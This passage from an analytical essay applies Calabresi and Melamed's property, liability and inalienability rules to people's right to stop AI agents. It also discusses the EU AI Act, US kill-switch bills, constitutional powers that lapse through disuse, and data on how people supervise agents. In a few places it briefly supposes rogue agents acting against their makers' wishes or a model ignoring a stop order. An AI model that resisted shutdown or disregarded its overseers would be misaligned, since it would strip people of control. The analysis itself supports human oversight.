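The property rule did best in the share example partly because only one person had to consent. An AI agent may need consent from many people, as the townspeople did at Guidacres. If everyone who had written to a user could veto an agent that reads her messages, one refusal might stop it, even if nearly everyone would have accepted a small payment.

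Speed is also a problem, since the client couldn't carefully review 500 trades a day. But a property rule doesn't have to require separate consent to each trade. The client can consent in advance to all trades of a certain kind and keep the right to withdraw it. The agent then pauses only if she objects, and the firm can use the pause to explain the trade or offer her better terms.

The harder problem is that a court can't act within seconds. The client may be legally entitled to an order forbidding the sale, but the agent could finish selling before her lawyer asks for one. If the buyer is entitled to keep the shares, the client can claim only damages. She then has only the protection of a liability rule, even though her contract gave her a property rule. A property rule therefore gives little protection against AI agents unless software enforces it before the transaction is complete.

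### When people should be unable to sign the right away

Under an inalienability rule, the client couldn't waive her right to stop the agent, whether in the small print or for a large payment. Calabresi and Melamed give several reasons for such rules, including harm to third parties. If Taney sells his land to a polluter, his neighbours suffer, and there may be too many of them to join together and pay him not to sell. The state could tax such sales, but if the tax would have to be so high that nobody would pay it, a ban achieves the same thing at less expense.

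A company that waived its right to stop a trading agent could harm other investors who had no part in the contract. If the risk can be estimated, legislators could charge for such waivers accordingly. They could ban waivers where the risk is too high or too hard to estimate.

Susan Rose-Ackerman's *Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights* (1985) treats bans on transfer as a second-best solution for cases where more direct remedies would be too hard to administer. Her reasons for such bans include helping a particular group and correcting market failures, such as harm to third parties and difficulty in coordinating many people's choices. She adds that some transfers, such as the sale of votes, are incompatible with a properly working democracy.

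Coordination is probably the strongest of these reasons to protect an ordinary company's override. Suppose two delivery firms each earn $10 million a year while their staff can stop their AI agents. If only one firm gives up the override, it becomes faster and earns $12 million, while its rival falls to $6 million. If both give it up, neither gains customers, and accidents reduce each firm's earnings to $8 million. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both firms give up the override and earn $8 million each. A ban on giving it up would leave each with $10 million, so both might welcome one.

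The argument from democracy applies more to a government's authority over AI than to a company's. A minister who signed away the state's right to switch off a system that decides welfare claims would bind later governments and the voters who elected them.

Calabresi and Melamed also mention Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't yield to a temptation he foresaw. They use the story to explain why people might want to limit their own future choices, but it also shows a drawback of making a right to override inalienable. Ulysses needed his crew to ignore his later orders. Similarly, a gambler might want a banking agent that refuses to release her savings at two in the morning, whatever she tells it. She couldn't make that arrangement if she could never give up her right to override the agent.

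The ban also helps some people at the expense of others. Calabresi and Melamed observe that forbidding sellers to exclude liability for defective products helps buyers who are injured but denies other buyers a lower price. If every AI service had to include a stop control with staff to respond to it, customers who never used it would pay for it too.

Forbidding only permanent waivers would avoid much of this drawback. The investment client could let the agent trade without asking her for a year but still change her mind in March. The gambler could have an exception that delayed her order until the next morning. Rose-Ackerman's work also distinguishes bans on sales from bans on gifts. A law could stop firms from offering discounts to customers who waive the right, while leaving customers free to waive it for their own reasons. That would reduce the commercial pressure, though customers might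 still be tempted to waive the right for convenience.

### Human oversight in European law and nuclear policy

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is close to an inalienability rule, because the developer and the customer can't agree to leave out the oversight features it requires. Developers must design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Another article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

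Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this date to December 2027 at the latest for systems used in areas such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

Article 14 protects the ability to override more than its use. A recruiter who never presses the stop button still complies, as long as the system and her employer make real oversight possible. The article probably doesn't cover the office-supplies agent, because buying paper isn't a high-risk use. National authorities enforce the rule. A job applicant rejected by a hiring system can complain to them, but the Act itself doesn't give her a claim for damages.

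Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for an inalienable human decision, because no payment could make up for a mistaken launch. In its defence authorisation act for 2025, the US Congress stated as policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires a positive human action. This goes further than a right to override, which works only if someone uses it in time, because under this principle a launch doesn't happen if nobody acts.

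But ordinary citizens have no practical way to enforce a statement of policy in court, and a lawsuit after a launch would be pointless. The protection comes mainly from military procedures and from locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code.

### The bills before Congress

In December 2026 members of Congress were considering several ways to control advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

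Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This resembles a property rule, because the company can't release the model without consent and pay for the harm later. Unlike an owner under a property rule, however, officials may not sell their consent. The approval also covers only the model's release, not each action it takes afterwards. An approved model could still sign up a business that uses it for an unwanted subscription, and that business would need its own right to stop it.

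The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, combines elements of all three rules. Under its liability rule, developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, a government testing centre, could require developers to maintain specified levels of human oversight, and they couldn't contract out of that duty. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, adds that the bill would include civil penalties and leave states free to adopt stronger protections. Hashim and colleagues point out that emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

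Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

An earlier bill deals with shutdown most directly. It would require the most powerful models to have a technical means of shutdown, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to use it in certain emergencies, such as a loss of control (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Penalties could reach $2 million a day for a company without the switch and $20 million a day for one that defied an order.

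The first penalty is probably large enough, since $2 million a day is $730 million a year and building a switch should cost much less. The second may be too small, because a company that made $30 million a day from a model could defy the order, pay the maximum and keep $10 million. If the fine were the only sanction, it would turn the order into a liability rule with a fixed price. Calabresi and Melamed suggest that criminal penalties may be needed to protect a property rule for much the same reason.

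Other proposals rely more on lawsuits. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make the operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would classify AI systems as products. Hawley said the act would let parents and other consumers sue when those products harm them or their children, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025).

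According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules, but experts warn that current law may not cover agents that act against their makers' wishes. If it doesn't, relying on it would leave some victims with nobody to sue. Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

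### Who can sue, and what software adds

A legal right to override is weak if the person who holds it can't go to court, or has no reason to.

| Rule | Who would usually act | Measure that works before anyone sues |
|---|---|---|
| Property rule | The holder, who asks a court to forbid the action | Payments that go through only with the holder's confirmation |
| Liability rule | Whoever suffered the harm, who claims damages | Insurance or a deposit, and records of each stop order |
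| Inalienability rule | A regulator, or the person who signed the right away | A stop control that no customer setting can disable |

Who can sue matters most for an inalienability rule. If both delivery firms secretly gave up their overrides, neither would want to report the other, and their customers wouldn't know. A regulator with the power to inspect the firms' systems could find out. Under the kill-switch bill, the Department of Homeland Security would impose the penalties, so if a model ignored a person's order, that person would depend on officials to act.

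Under a liability rule, good records can matter as much as the right to sue. The investment client has to prove that she gave the order before the agent finished selling. If the firm keeps the only log, it controls her evidence. An independent log showing when she gave the order and when each later sale occurred would raise her chance of winning (s in the formula above). Raising s from 20 to 50 per cent would increase the firm's expected payment from $4,000 to $10,000 and give it a reason to stop.

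Software can also provide the time needed for a property rule to work. If the firm held each sale for ten minutes before making it final, the client could cancel it without going to court. The delay might make her miss a good price in a fast market, so it suits large sales better than small ones.

A stop control that nobody can disable has its own risk, because anyone who steals the client's password can use it too. The firm could let a stop order take effect immediately and check afterwards who gave it, but require stronger proof of identity before the agent restarts.

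## What happens to override rights that go unused

A stop control may work on the day a company installs it and then sit untouched for years. Suppose the manager in charge of the office-supplies agent has had the right to cancel its orders for three years and has never cancelled one. Her right could weaken in four ways:

- A court could decide that she no longer has it.
- Her colleagues and suppliers could stop expecting her to use it.
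- She could forget how to use it, or her successor could never learn.
- Other people could come to depend so heavily on the agent's orders that cancelling them would do too much damage.

Constitutions provide the longest record of how disuse affects a power's legal force and people's expectations. Many contain reserve powers, which an official keeps for exceptional cases and seldom or never uses.

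### Powers that survive in the text

After the British Parliament passes a bill, the monarch must assent before it becomes law. Nobody has abolished the power to refuse, but no monarch has used it since 1708, when Queen Anne followed her ministers' advice and blocked a bill to arm a militia in Scotland.

Canada's federal cabinet can disallow a provincial law within a year of receiving a copy. Dalwood (*Original Powers*, 2024) reports that it disallowed 65 laws up to 1896, 31 more by 1920 and another 16 by 1943. The last was an Alberta law that restricted land deals with "enemy aliens" and Hutterites, a religious community. A province's lieutenant governor, who represents the Crown, can also "reserve" a bill for the federal cabinet to decide. In 1961, Saskatchewan's lieutenant governor reserved a bill on mining contracts. The federal government hadn't asked him to, and it soon approved the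 bill.

Both powers remain in Canada's constitution. In 1938 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that disallowance was still in force and that the cabinet only had to follow the written procedure to use it.

Britain once had a similar power over Canada's federal laws, which it could disallow within two years of receiving a copy. Canada stopped sending copies in the 1940s, so the two years can't begin. A company could also lose an override without noticing. If the manager may cancel any order within a day of receiving notice, and the notices go to a mailbox nobody reads, she still has the right but never gets the chance to use it.

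### Constitutional desuetude

The law professor Richard Albert argues in *Los métodos de la reforma informal* that a written constitutional rule can stop binding politicians through disuse, a process he calls constitutional desuetude. The disuse must last a long time, and politicians must knowingly leave the rule unused and publicly repudiate it. The text stays the same, but using the rule becomes politically unthinkable.

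Albert thinks disallowance meets these conditions. When the federal government objects to a provincial law today, it can challenge the law in court or ask the courts for an opinion, so judges now handle many of the disputes that the government once settled through disallowance.

Dalwood, who wants the government to disallow provincial laws that restrict transgender people's rights, disagrees for two reasons. One is that people who oppose current practice can appeal to a written constitution, which they couldn't do if disuse cancelled the text. The other is that Canadian politicians never repudiated the power, and left it in place knowing that it could be abolished. A constitutional deal in 1971 would have abolished it, but Quebec refused. Ten years later the provinces insisted on being able to override parts of a new Charter of Rights, and Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau withdrew his offer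 to give up disallowance.

The historical objection is a good answer to Albert's third condition. But a government can keep a power as a bargaining chip without being willing to use it, and Canada's government has gone to court instead for 80 years, which suggests that it has not been willing. The power probably still exists in law, but hardly anyone expects the cabinet to use it.

The notwithstanding clause, the override that the provinces won in 1981, shows that such expectations can change quickly. It lets a legislature pass a law despite certain Charter rights, for up to five years at a time. In *Section 33*, Billingsley (2002) called the clause a "sleeping giant" that more frequent use could wake. Albert placed it somewhere between illegitimacy and desuetude in *The Reincarnation of the Notwithstanding Clause*, and in 2018 he published a chapter called *The Desuetude of the Notwithstanding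 Clause*. Legislatures used the clause once between 2002 and 2017 and have used it twelve times since 2018.

On 27 November 2026, six of the seven Supreme Court of Canada judges who decided *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026) held that Quebec had validly used the notwithstanding clause to protect a law that bans many public servants from wearing religious symbols. The majority said that a legislature needs no substantive justification for using the clause, according to CBA National Magazine's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026).

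Canada's notwithstanding clause was probably easier to revive than disallowance would be. A legislature can use the clause by an ordinary majority vote, and Quebec had used it often in the 1980s, so there were precedents to follow. Disallowance would require the federal government to annul a provincial law, and nobody now in office has ever done that.

### The dismissal of an Australian prime minister

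In October 1975 the opposition in Australia's Senate began blocking the budget of Gough Whitlam's government. On 11 November the Governor-General, Sir John Kerr, who represented the Queen, dismissed Whitlam and made the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, caretaker prime minister. No Governor-General had dismissed a prime minister since Australia became a federation in 1901, but the dismissal took effect within hours. The Senate passed the budget that afternoon, officials accepted Fraser's authority, and he won the December election by a very large majority.

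Using the power nonetheless provoked a backlash against Kerr. Protesters followed him for the rest of his time in office, and he resigned in 1977. Many Australians still regard the dismissal as an abuse of the power, and no Governor-General has dismissed a prime minister since.

Kerr's power was meant to control Whitlam, but he gave Whitlam no warning before using it because he feared that Whitlam would ask the Queen to dismiss him first. The secrecy made Whitlam's dismissal look like an ambush. A company using an AI agent can avoid both the secrecy and the risk of removal. It can publish when it would expect to stop the agent, and it can make sure that neither the agent nor its vendor can cancel the manager's access.

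### Waiver and no-waiver clauses

Courts are generally reluctant to treat disuse as repeal. *Section 19*, a study of how legal rules change, discusses an American case in which a court upheld an old criminal law and treated its disuse as a question of fairness to the defendant, including whether he had fair notice. Fair notice also matters in contract law, where people can lose rights much faster than under a constitution.

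A party waives a contractual right by knowingly giving it up, and a court can infer this from the party's conduct. Suppose a vendor runs the office-supplies agent under a contract that requires the company's approval for every order above $500. Over a year the agent places 40 such orders without asking, and the company pays every invoice. When the company objects to the next order, the vendor can argue that the company has waived the requirement.

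The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in almost every American state, calls this kind of history a "course of performance". It counts only if the company knew what the vendor was doing and had an opportunity to object. The contract's express terms carry more weight when a court interprets the agreement, but the history can still show that the company waived the approval requirement. The company can restore the requirement for future orders by giving reasonable notice, unless the vendor has changed its position so much that restoring it would be unjust, for example by closing the office that handled approval requests.

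Companies try to prevent such arguments with a no-waiver clause, which provides that a party doesn't lose a right by failing to enforce it. Courts differ over how far to honour these clauses:

| Case | What the party with the right had tolerated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Shields v. Bradberry* (Texas, 2017) | Rent that often arrived late | The clause protected the landlord |
| *Moe v. John Deere* (South Dakota, 1994) | Late payments for a tractor | The lender had to give notice before repossessing it |
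| *Tele2 v. Post Office* (England, 2009) | A missing guarantee, for almost a year | The Post Office lost its right to end the contract over it |

The Texas court reasoned that a landlord can't waive a no-waiver clause merely by doing what the clause allows. The English court thought that the Post Office had to choose between ending the contract and continuing it, and that by carrying on for so long it had chosen to continue, despite the clause. A company with an AI vendor should therefore include the clause but not rely on it. Sending a short written objection to each breach takes little effort and is much safer.

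A residual control right is less vulnerable to waiver than a step-in right with a list of triggers. If a company may stop an agent only after a breach, each breach it ignores strengthens the vendor's argument that it has waived the right. But if the company may stop the agent for any reason, a year without stopping it is consistent with keeping the right, because the company has been satisfied with the agent.

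### Losing the skill to take over

In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually took away the automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, though they were rusty. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

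A study of Polish doctors suggests that skills can decline quickly. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so part of the fall could have other causes, such as a different mix of patients or a heavier workload.

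The pilots' results are the more useful guide to overrides. Pressing a stop button takes almost no skill, and the office-supplies manager will remember how to do it. She is more likely to lose her knowledge of when to press it and which supplier to call afterwards.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some idea of how much this knowledge is worth. The company analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had a model rate each user's expertise in the task. The table covers sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test.

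| User's expertise in the task | At least partly successful | Abandoned without any code |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 60% | 19% |
| Intermediate to expert | 80–81% | 5–7% |

By a stricter measure, which required evidence such as passing tests, success rose from 4 per cent for novices to 15 per cent for experts. The study didn't follow anyone whose skills were fading, and the model may have rated some users as experts partly because their sessions went well. But most of the benefit came between novice and intermediate. If that also holds for people who have to take over from an agent, a company's staff need only a working knowledge of the job.

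An owner can become more dependent on an AI system while the skills needed to work without it decline. In the earlier warehouse example, stopping the system cost 60 a day for 30 days, or 1,800. Suppose the owner then goes five years without stopping it. The old planners have left, so the warehouse would earn only 20 a day without the system. More software now relies on it, so replacing it would take 60 days. Stopping would then cost 80 a day for 60 days, or 4,800. The owner would once have stopped the system over a fault that threatened 3,000 of damage, but now it would be cheaper to accept the damage.

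### How supervision changes with experience

As people get used to an AI agent, they approve fewer of its actions one by one. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, the share of Claude Code sessions without individual approvals had roughly doubled by the time people reached 750 sessions. This looks like an override falling into disuse. But interruptions increased too, from 5 per cent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one stop and the next.)

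Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently, by watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the figures, since 9 per cent is nearly double 5 per cent but still leaves 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted.

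The figures can't show whether experienced users catch more mistakes, because nobody knows how many mistakes there were. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may take on harder tasks. The following example combines the real interruption rates with invented figures to show how much this matters.

| In 1,000 turns | New user | Experienced user, similar tasks | Experienced user, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
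| Turns with a serious mistake | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Interruptions | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Interruptions that stop a mistake | 16 | 32 | 36 |
| Share of mistakes stopped | 40% | 80% | 30% |

The rate of interruptions per action also depends on the number of actions in a turn. In Anthropic's later study, each instruction from a novice led to about 5 actions and each instruction from an expert to about 12. If new and experienced users differ in the same way, new users interrupt once in every 100 actions and experienced users once in every 133. The comparison is rough because one study grouped people by how long they had used the product and the other by their knowledge of the task.

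Other figures from the autonomy study are open to both readings. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because the agent needed less help. Among Anthropic's business customers, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Approving every step of a long task is impractical, as Anthropic points out, but a long task also gives an agent more chances to go wrong.

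Users who had stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less, so the rise in interruptions is decent evidence against neglect, but weaker evidence that supervision has improved. Programming is also unusually easy to supervise, because people can run the code and see whether it works. A manager who stopped approving paper contracts one by one might not notice a bad one until the invoice arrived.

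### Deterrence or decay

An override with no recorded uses may still be fully effective, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. The property-rights theory supports this argument, since control rights affect bargaining even if nobody exercises them. In the earlier example of a platform that could block a user's shopping agent, the platform gained 4 from a veto it never used.

An override right deters only those who know about it, expect the holder to use it and would lose something if she did. An AI vendor can meet all three conditions because it wants to keep its contract, but an AI agent may meet none of them. If the agent behaves well because of its training, it would do so without the override, and the manager can't tell from a clean record whether the override still works.

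The best evidence comes from cases where the holder of the right had a reason to use it. In September 2019 the British Parliament passed a law, against the government's wishes, that required the prime minister to ask for a delay to Brexit. This was an obvious time for ministers to advise the Queen to refuse assent, if they ever could, but she assented. Since 1943, Canadian provinces have also passed laws that the federal government opposed strongly enough to fight in court. Fear of a veto didn't deter these legislatures, so the disuse suggests that the veto powers have decayed.

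A company can look for similar evidence about an AI agent:

| Evidence | If the override deters | If the override has decayed |
|---|---|---|
| A review of past actions | Few deserved an override | Many did, and nobody stopped them |
| Mistakes planted as a test | Staff stop most of them | Staff miss most of them |
| Questions to the vendor | The vendor changes its plans | The vendor carries on as before |
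| An unannounced order to stop | The agent stops within minutes | Nobody can find the password |

A review has to be fairly large to be informative. If the company checks 300 orders at random and finds nothing wrong, it can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all orders are bad. If the agent has placed 10,000 orders, almost 100 could still be bad. A clean review also doesn't show whether the result is due to deterrence or good training. To find out, the company would have to compare the vendor's conduct at sites where staff often use the override with its conduct at sites where they never do.

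### Drills, expiry dates and staff who can take over

Drills are the most direct remedy for lost skill. Suppose stopping an agent takes five steps: reaching the person on call, logging in, finding the right agent, cancelling its passwords and starting to order by hand. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of failing after a year without practice, all five succeed 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). If drills reduce each chance to 1 per cent, the figure rises to 95 per cent. For a company that faces one emergency every four years and loses an extra $200,000 if the stop fails, the improvement is worth about $8,900 a year. Four drills a year at $2,000 each would cost $8,000, so they would just be worth it.

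Drills in which nothing really stops have a limited effect on dependence, because everybody else can keep relying on the agent. Using the override on a schedule reduces dependence more. Netflix wrote a program that shut down its own servers at random during working hours, so its engineers had to build services that kept working without them. The warehouse could run without its AI system for one day every quarter, which would cost 4 × 60 = 240 a year. If this kept the cost of a real stoppage at 1,800 instead of 4,800, it would pay for itself as long as the owner expected to need a real stoppage more than once every 12.5 years. The shutdowns would also remind the vendor and the customers that the owner is willing to use the switch. Full-day shutdowns suit a warehouse better than an ambulance service, which would need to practise in one district at a time or at quiet hours.

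Expiry dates limit the agent's authority rather than maintain the person's skill. If the agent's permission to place orders ends after 90 days unless somebody renews it, control returns to people if nobody pays attention, instead of staying with the agent.

Canada's experience suggests that renewal can become a formality. The notwithstanding clause has a five-year limit so that voters and legislators will reconsider each use. Pal (2024), in *Democracy and the Notwithstanding Clause*, warns against expecting too much accountability from the limit, because elections are an imperfect way to punish past misuse. Quebec has renewed its override for the religious symbols law once, and about half of the bills that have used the clause since 2018 passed with very little debate. A manager who receives a renewal request every 90 days may approve it as automatically as she does everything else.

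Renewal is a stronger check if it requires more than a click. The company could require a recent successful drill, a review of a random sample of orders, and a list of the agent's unused permissions, which would then lapse. It could also ask someone outside the team, with no power to stop the agent, to record any objections before the manager renews its authority. Four of the seven judges in the Quebec case gave courts a similar role, holding that a court may still declare a law inconsistent with the Charter even though the clause keeps the law in force. The company would need to choose expiry dates carefully so that, for example, a payroll agent's authority doesn't run out on payday.

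Keeping staff able to take over is the most expensive remedy, because it means paying them for work that an agent could do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists the loss of human skills among the gradual harms of AI agents, and argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, however capable it is. A company could leave one order in ten to its staff, including some difficult ones. Routine orders would keep them practiced at the manual steps, but Casner's pilots had more trouble working out what was wrong and what to do next.
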